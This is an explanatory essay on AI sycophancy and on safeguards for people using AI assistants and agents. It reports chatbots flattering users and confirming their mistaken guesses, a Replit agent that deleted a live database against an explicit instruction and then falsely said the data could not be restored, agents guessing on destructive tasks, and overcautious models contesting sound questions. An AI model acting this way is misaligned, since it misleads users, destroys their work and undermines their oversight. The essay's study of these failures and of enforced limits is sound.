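OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

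OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

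OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But the user trial was a poor way to catch the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

### A mistaken belief that returns as confirmation

An assistant can mislead people by choosing true examples that fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, 8-10-12 is a valid example, but it fits both her guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show her that the guess is too narrow.

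Suppose she thinks the two rules are equally likely, and that half of all even-number sequences would happen to go up by two. If a random example fits her guess, she should raise the guess's probability from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. A second such example should raise it to 80%, and a third to 89%. But if the chatbot chose the examples because they fit her guess, they would have fitted it whichever rule was true, so they give her no evidence for it and she should stay at 50%.

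A user who believes the examples she receives are a fair sample can go wrong even if she has no bias of her own. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that someone who reasons this way gets no closer to the truth on average, while a person who keeps receiving examples based on one guess becomes surer of that guess.

In the experiment, 557 people each did three rounds with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. In each round, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

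| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from valid sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The bottom row matters most for ordinary use because that chatbot was not instructed to be agreeable, yet its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random examples also failed, but they learned that their guesses were poor.

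The researchers had not planned the comparison with random examples in advance, and more people dropped out of that group than any other. Dropouts cannot explain the gap, though. About 16% of the group gave no final rating, and even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the success rate would still have been about 25%. A bigger limitation is that the puzzle was abstract and little depended on solving it. People may question examples more carefully when their money or health is at stake.

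*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with a more realistic task. In it, 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement with the endorsing chatbot and 49.3% with the correcting one. They brought similar misconceptions to both and relied on both about equally often, and 71% said they noticed no difference between the two. One student who had spent several exchanges on an irrelevant fix explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

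The researchers designed the two chatbots to differ as much as possible, and results varied widely from student to student. The system that identified misconceptions also had the solutions to both tasks, which an everyday assistant would not have, so the 49.3% is closer to what correction could achieve than to what users get now.

### Why people may prefer the assistant that agrees

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that users like sycophancy, so training on their approval is unlikely to remove it. The study first compared 11 models with people who had answered requests for advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. In a test on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

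In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those with a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. The effects remained after accounting for people's familiarity with AI, so experience with chatbots probably doesn't protect people much.

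In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four sets of hidden instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

| Instructions to the model | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides in a quarrel they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
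| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | 20% | 19% |
| None | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 45% | 59% | 41% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 9% | 72% | 63% |

On ordinary questions with no user pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. The instructions affected whether the model kept to a correct answer when someone objected, but barely changed its ability to work out answers. The model without special instructions also usually judged a piece of work more favourably when the user said they really liked it. An assistant asked to check a budget may therefore review it too favourably if the user says she is pleased with it.

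Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of five for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would reject the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers.

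These ratings do not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks. The instructions also affected tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful assistant could be both accurate and popular. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly raise its ratings, so companies may gain little by doing so.

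The experiments also did not detect much harm. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good in every group. But the emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which many people can write well without help.

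### Assistants that question the request

The same responsiveness lets an assistant question what the user has asked for, which a formula cannot do. BullshitBench, a test described by Arena, measures this using 100 questions that contain real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help, perhaps because they spent it constructing an answer. Three AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, judged the responses and agreed about 80% of the time.

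*RPCBench* (2026) tested whether models challenge false premises in requests for recommendations. It paired each flawed request with a nearly identical sound one, so that a model couldn't do well by objecting to everything. The 11 models tested on 400 pairs caught 49.45% of the false premises and wrongly challenged only 0.55% of the sound requests. An objection from one of these models was therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that a request was sound.

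Asking a model to be more critical can make it challenge sound questions as well as false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a model that was told to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model contested 74% of false premises, but also 57% of sound questions. For example, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, was an antibiotic.

Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 requests contain a false premise. If each model kept the rates from its own study, the results would be:

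| | False premises challenged | Sound requests challenged | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RPCBench* models | 25 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 83% |
| Model told to look for false assumptions | 37 of 50 | 542 of 950 | 6% |

The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only illustrative. But non-expert users often can't tell a good correction from a bad one, and they would soon learn to ignore the second kind of assistant.

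Rates also differ greatly between products. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's device. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Its rate was 42.7 percentage points higher than that of one comparable small model and 56.4 points higher than that of another.

When a request is ambiguous rather than mistaken, the best response is often a question. The tests with deliberately vague requests found that models seldom ask one, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) examined whether this is because they miss the ambiguity. It used questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous,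 but no model sought clarification in more than about 5% of cases when simply asked the question. Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask.

Some of that apparent recognition is overcaution, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest. Su and Cardie suggest that training has rewarded direct answers more than questions. If so, the problem would be related to sycophancy, since people tend to like getting an answer at once.

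Assistants can also decline a request, though refusing harmful requests does little to prevent honest mistakes. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

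### An agent that deleted a live database

A user who receives a wrong answer usually has some time to check it before acting, but an agent can act before the user has a chance to check. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, and had started and sold a software company himself. He was an expert in the business but not a professional programmer, so he relied on the agent for the code.

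Lemkin described what happened in a series of public posts. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent still had access to the application's live database, and it ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the development database from the live one. Lemkin also posted the agent's explanations of why it had acted, but these are weak evidence, since models are poor at describing their own behaviour. If Lemkin had believed the false statement about restoring the data, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

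Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the database prevented the agent from deleting records. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) found the same distinction in the code of 12 open-source projects for building personal agents. Whether a limit held depended on whether the program's code enforced it or it was only written in the agent's instructions. Users could not tell which kind of limit they had by talking to the agent.

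Many requests are less clear than Lemkin's. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex harmless but incomplete instructions for managing live computer systems. The 2,208 versions varied in how clearly they stated the aim, how certain the target was and how much damage a wrong action could do. When details were missing, the agents mostly guessed instead of failing. They chose much worse actions when the target was uncertain, and signs that a mistake would do serious damage barely made them less willing to act. If an employee were told to delete "the old customer database" and found two, one of them still used by customers, they would probably ask before deleting either.

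### Whether to call it user error

Some people would call Lemkin's loss user error. He chose to put valuable records in an application that an agent was still building, and he carried on after complaining publicly that it had made changes he didn't want. He knew what the data was worth, which the provider could not know for each of its customers. Someone who takes on a programmer's work arguably also takes on the duty to work on a copy. Protecting people from every mistake has drawbacks too. An agent that can't change anything important is of limited use, and Sisson made a similar case in the 1980s for letting employees query company data themselves. Users who expect somebody else to bear every loss may also take less care.

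The opposing argument is that people who blame "user error" stop investigating once they reach the last person involved. Replit, not Lemkin, decided that the agent could reach live data while it was developing the application. Replit could also change that for every customer at once, whereas each customer would otherwise have to discover the danger separately. Feng and colleagues argue that responsibility should follow such choices, which designers make in code, hidden instructions and default settings before a conversation begins. Sycophancy strengthens the argument, because it makes little sense to blame users for failing to notice it when 71% of students can't tell a chatbot that endorses their mistakes from one that corrects them.

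Employers also make some of these choices. Thorne and Collins describe how quality-control workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant falsified safety records in 1999 by copying completed inspection spreadsheets and changing the batch numbers. The workers knew what they were doing, but a public inquiry held management more responsible for keeping safety-critical records in an unprotected spreadsheet. An employer that gives staff an agent with access to customer records makes a similar decision, though its staff may never intend any harm.

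Users are sometimes designers too. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people, six with no prior programming experience, who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding features such as long-term memory and timers that let the agent start a conversation. They had made some of the risky choices themselves, often using parts that other people had designed. Those who added enforced limits typically did so after something went wrong.

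The second argument is stronger in Lemkin's case. He had given the instruction that should have prevented the deletion, and Replit could have enforced it. "User error" would be a fairer description if Replit had kept the live database separate and told him plainly what connecting it would allow, and he had connected it anyway.

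## Which safeguards from end-user computing still work

After the agent deleted Lemkin's records, Replit began separating the development database from the live one, a precaution that professional programmers usually take. Researchers have recommended many other safeguards for people who build their own systems, mostly in spreadsheets, but have tested few of them. Some of these safeguards rely on features of spreadsheets that AI assistants may lack. For example, a corrected formula stays correct, and a colleague can read the formula behind a total.

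### A control for each stage

Alavi and Weiss matched controls to the risks that arise at each stage of an application's life. The controls were general, and managers were meant to choose those that suited their organisation. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists typical stages for a spreadsheet and notes that people can introduce errors at any of them. For the accounts manager's spending summary, matching controls to risks at each stage might produce the following list.

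| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what is needed | She forgets that suppliers give refunds | Ask a colleague who handles payments what the total should include |
| Design | Nobody can see why the limit is £100 | Put the limit in its own cell, with a note |
| Building | The formula stops at row 500, but the list is longer | Have someone else read the formula |
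| Testing | She tries only March, which has no refunds | Add a month that has one |
| Use | A colleague types a number over the formula | Lock the cell |

Users commonly type numbers over formulas. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company in which about 30% of the spreadsheets had this error. Locking the formula cells takes little effort and prevents the mistake even when users never read the instructions. Yet in the surveys he reviewed, no more than half of spreadsheets had locked formula cells.

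A spreadsheet's test results stay valid until someone changes the file, but an assistant may need testing again after an update that its user never hears about. A user can also put a standing instruction into daily use by writing one sentence, with no obvious point at which to stop and test it. The list of stages is still a useful reminder of what to check, but with an assistant, someone has to keep repeating the tests.

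### Inspecting the work

In 2000, Panko considered cell-by-cell inspection the only method that researchers had shown to be effective against spreadsheet errors. Inspectors preferably work in teams, because one person misses too many errors. Even teams of professional programmers find only about 80% of the errors in code. Software companies therefore devote about a third of their development effort to testing, and errors still remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines.

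If spreadsheets reached those rates, a result that depends on 100 cells would have a 10% to 26% chance of being wrong under the accumulation formula, compared with 98% at the laboratory error rate. But few companies do the work needed to reach them. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2005) reports a survey of finance professionals in which 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting. Only about a third said their firm tested more than a quarter of these spreadsheets, and most of what they called testing was only looking the spreadsheet over.

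Inspection works only if there is something to inspect and it stays the same afterwards. Colleagues can inspect a formula written by an assistant just as they would one written by a person, so users can ask for a formula instead of a total. Once checked, the formula will keep working the same way even if the assistant changes. But when the assistant works out the total itself, checking one answer is little evidence that the next will be right. Inspection also requires someone who can read the formula or code, and people often ask for an AI-built application because they can't.

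In a newer approach, users inspect an agent's work while it is in progress. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each important change, explains it, and shows the formula and cells involved. The user can question or correct that step before the agent continues.

Sixteen people tested PISTA, 12 of them graduate students and the other four financial analysts. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with the same agent without PISTA's added features. The tasks involved looking up prices, summarising data and removing duplicates.

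| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the task's requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Average number of problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average number of points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Sabouri and colleagues report only the last of these differences as statistically significant. PISTA seems to have helped people understand the agent's work, but their spreadsheets were hardly any better. The number of problems found includes some that the software pointed out, and it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers did not plant a known number of errors.

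Several participants said PISTA had revealed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare how many errors people missed with each agent. One participant said that because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", so the explanations may also lead some people to check less.

### Agreeing on a plan or a test first

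Guides to good spreadsheet practice usually recommend designing a spreadsheet before building it and keeping all the assumptions in one section. Panko found no experiments showing that such methods reduce errors. In an unpublished study of his own, spreadsheets with a separate assumptions section had almost the same error rate as those without one. He suggests that separating the inputs from the logic may even make a spreadsheet harder to inspect.

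Planning might help more with an agent, because the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each did one task with an ordinary Excel agent and a similar task with an agent in "Plan Mode". Half made a budget and a schedule, and the others used large datasets to choose a holiday and a film. In Plan Mode, the agent asked questions and then proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could change before the agent edited the workbook.

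| | Plan Mode | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements the user mentioned, on average | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of all requirements mentioned only after the agent had made edits | 14% | 41% |
| Average time on the task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so they were evidently willing to supply missing information. But Plan Mode mainly led them to mention their requirements earlier and did not uncover many more. The finished workbooks were similar with and without Plan Mode, though people preferred Plan Mode on most measures.

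Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw. The other 14 may have received a good plan or may not have examined it closely. Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

The experiment does not show whether planning prevents errors, because the tasks were matters of taste with no correct answer. The researchers also told the agent to leave technical details out of its plans. A user could therefore notice from a plan that a budget had no category for rent, but could not see that the formula for rent would be wrong. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which has since added a Plan Mode to Excel's assistant.

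A user can also state in advance what the result should be. Programmers call this test-driven development, and Thorne and Sarkar (2025), in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models*, propose it for people who ask an assistant for formulas or code. Before asking for her spending formula, the accounts manager might write down that invoices of £6,000 and £40 and a refund of £5,000 should give a total of £1,000. Her formula would give £6,000, because it leaves out negative amounts, so she would immediately know it was wrong. But if she had forgotten about refunds when she described the formula, she would probably leave them out of the test too.

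Requiring users to write tests first is still a proposal, with no trial results. Thorne and Sarkar planned an experiment with 40 to 50 computing students, comparing those who used ChatGPT freely with those who had to write tests first. The students would be writing Python programs, so even a good result would be weak evidence about people who can't program. Thorne and Sarkar also cite a 2024 study in which including tests raised models' success rates on programming problems, but someone still has to write tests that cover the cases that matter.

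### Comparing totals with an independent source

Reconciliation means comparing a figure with one that someone calculated or recorded separately. It can reveal an error without anyone having to find the faulty cell. At Fidelity, the financial records correctly showed a loss, so comparing the spreadsheet with them would have revealed the missing minus sign. Thorne and Collins describe how Crypto.com mistakenly transferred A$10.5 million and didn't notice for seven months because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund.

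The two figures have to be independent. At Allfirst, office staff were supposed to obtain their own data to calculate how much risk John Rusnak was taking. Panko and Ordway recount that he persuaded them to use data from his computer, which he had manipulated, so their calculation could no longer expose him.

Reconciliation still works with an assistant because it checks the result, however the assistant reached it. The accounts manager's successor could compare the total in each summary with the total in the company's ledger. If the summary left out the courier, he would find a gap of at least £2,400 and could ask what was missing. He would have to do this every month, because a correct summary in March does not guarantee one in April. He should also get the ledger total from the accounting system, because the same assistant might leave out the same invoices if he asked it for the total.

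Asking the same question twice is a weaker check. Panko recommends a similar check for data entry, in which people type everything twice and the spreadsheet highlights any differences. This works because typing errors are fairly random, so a person is unlikely to make the same one twice. But an assistant may well repeat a mistake, especially if the request is misleading.

Much of an assistant's work can't be checked against a total. A user can check a summary of 60 invoices by counting them, but can check advice about a tenancy dispute only by comparing each claim with the tenancy agreement or the law. Most people will just read the advice and judge whether it sounds right. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the saying that whiskey is the most popular of the things that do not cure a cold. He still recommends looking over results, because it takes little effort and catches a few errors,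 but he warns people not to stop there.

### Deciding what to review and what to release

Nobody can inspect every spreadsheet, so Thorne and Collins recommend reviewing them according to the importance of the decisions that depend on them. A small file that sets a tax rate needs more attention than a large model that nobody acts on. In Gallatin County, Montana, an error in a spreadsheet used to set taxes led people to overpay by $8.5 million, and the county had to cut the fire department's budget to make up the difference.

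This principle applies to assistants too, but organisations have to classify tasks instead of tools. One employee may use the same assistant to write a birthday message and to work out redundancy pay, and only the second needs a careful review. An agent's permissions also matter, since a mistake is easier to fix in a draft payment than in a payment the agent has already sent. The organisation still needs to know what people are doing, because it can't review shadow AI it doesn't know about, and leaving users to decide what was critical did not work at APEX.

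To prevent leaks through hidden data, Thorne and Collins recommend releasing a PDF or a CSV file (a plain-text table) instead of the original workbook. Either format would have left out the extra sheet in the Northern Irish police file. CSV files need some care because Excel exports hidden rows to them, but anyone who opens the file, including the sender, can then see those rows. Because advice alone did not end such leaks, Thorne and Collins want organisations to prevent staff from sending original workbooks outside the organisation.

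Users can take the same precaution with an assistant's answer by copying the part they need into a new document instead of sharing a link to the conversation. They can also limit what they give the assistant, because it may be able to read hidden sheets in an uploaded workbook. AI-built applications are harder to protect this way because many need a live connection to their data and depend on the database's access rules.

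### Local experts and training

The "gardeners" whom Gantt and Nardi met tested colleagues' macros before sharing them, and a local expert could do the same for an assistant's standing instructions. The expert could try an instruction on several months of invoices and record what it does, so that 20 colleagues wouldn't each have to test it. A macro that works for the expert will usually work the same way for a colleague, but an instruction may not, because the colleague's assistant has different memories and settings. The expert's results also become outdated when the provider updates the model.

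Colleagues need to know that this help exists. A member of APEX's support staff told Rockart and Flannery that a significant number of users had never heard of the support groups. People who can ask an assistant to build something in an afternoon have even less reason to look for a colleague who might spot a problem. The experts need support too. Many at APEX were losing touch with their original field without becoming computing professionals, and Rockart and Flannery thought planning their careers was perhaps the most important task for managers.

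Training aims to make users less dependent on such help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn when a model was likely to fail. Twenty people said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, before and after learning about its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen got better at predicting the model's failures, but the results varied greatly by subject.

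| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People seem to have done worse in some subjects because they were given a description of the model's weaknesses and applied it to questions that the description didn't fit. A little training can therefore make people more confident in cases where they shouldn't be.

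The study had no control group, so some of the overall improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than the others, which is encouraging for non-experts, but the groups were small.

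An earlier study of the same method found that teaching did not make people's answers more accurate when they used a language model. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly distrust the model without being able to answer the question alone. That is a fair point, but it also shows the limits of training, since a non-expert who learns that an assistant is unreliable on drug interactions still needs to ask a pharmacist about them.

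Lessons about a model's weaknesses also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues considered a type of question worth teaching if the model got at least a third of those questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one type did for GPT-4o, a newer model, and even someone who learned it perfectly would be warned of only 11.2% of that model's errors. If later models' errors are similarly scattered, lists of weaknesses will become less useful than general habits such as reconciling totals.

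### What the EU now requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, according to the think tank Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), relaxed this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

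The measures must still take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. The duty also covers contractors who use AI on the organisation's behalf, but it does not require training for customers or people using an assistant at home. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that organisations do not need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. It recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

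An organisation can therefore comply with Article 4 without showing that its staff make fewer mistakes. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, published before the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective. Interface reports that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 requires. It recommends developing reliable ways to measure AI literacy before introducing certificates, because certification could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

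### Preparing for an assistant that varies

An assistant that answers a question correctly today may answer it wrongly tomorrow, so it requires some precautions that a fixed formula does not. For important tasks, someone should run each test request several times and repeat the tests after every known update. A local expert could do this for a whole department. But even 20 correct runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 14%, and ordinary users will rarely run enough tests to rule out uncommon failures.

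Limiting the damage from an agent's mistakes is often easier than showing through tests that it rarely makes them. Suppose an agent pays 500 invoices a month and has passed 299 test runs without a mistake. Its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or about five wrong payments a month. If the bank blocks any payment by the agent above £200, five wrong payments would cost at most £1,000. Without the limit, a single misplaced decimal point could cost far more. The limit still caps each payment if the tests were poor or the model has since changed, though the agent could make more mistakes than expected.

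Such a limit needs to be in the software or the bank's systems, because an agent may not follow an instruction. Kumar and colleagues found this while building Plan Mode, when a single agent with instructions for both planning and editing sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it should have been planning. They fixed this by moving planning to a separate agent that could read the workbook but had no tools for changing it. Like a locked cell, this prevents the mistake without anyone having to watch for it.

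Users also need a way to undo what an agent has done. Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues tried a simpler version on eight people. Five were reluctant to correct the agent because they couldn't tell what else a correction would change, and some wanted a way to go back. So when a user makes a major change, PISTA keeps the original version and creates a second one alongside it. Fifteen of the 16 people in the main experiment used this feature, most more than once. Being able to undo a change may help people correct errors as well as recover from them.

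A company could require an agent to get approval only for actions that can't be undone. The company can restore a spreadsheet from a backup, provided the agent can't delete the backup too, but it can't unsend an email containing a customer's medical history. If the agent asked for approval of every small step, users would probably start approving without looking, as they do with other repeated warnings.

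### The case against heavy control

Rockart and Flannery feared that companies would respond to the growth of end-user computing by restricting it too much. They based this on an earlier theory that companies adopt computing in four stages. After a few early successes, its use spreads faster than anyone can manage, then alarmed executives impose strict controls, and finally the company learns to use computers well. When executives had imposed such controls on central computing departments, many companies had ended "much worthwhile work", and some had fallen far behind. Rockart and Flannery thought most companies had not yet reached the stage of strict control over end users.

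They wanted managers to develop policies, support and controls together, with proper documentation and checks for critical applications. But they thought it might be too early to impose some measures, such as making everyone use the same standard pieces of code. In *Strategies for End-User Computing*, Alavi, Nelson and Weiss (1987) compared five strategies for managing end users and advised when to adopt each.

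A ban can also hide an activity without stopping it. APEX's cap on computing staff pushed programming into other departments, where the company found it harder to see and manage. Employees whose company bans AI assistants could use personal accounts on their own phones. The company would have no record of what they shared and could not help them check the results. This is an inference from APEX's experience, and a ban may work better where the employer can enforce it or offers an approved alternative.

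Some narrow bans are reasonable even if they prevent some useful work. After the Afghan leak, few people would argue that officials should be free to paste a list of refugees into any assistant they like. But if an organisation treats every request as though it contained such a list, people will have a reason to avoid its rules altogether.

Controls also take time, usually from people trying to finish something else. Plan Mode added only about a minute and a half to a task, but employees in a hurry may skip even that. An employer can set up some safeguards in advance, such as read-only access and regular backups, that don't depend on employees taking extra time.
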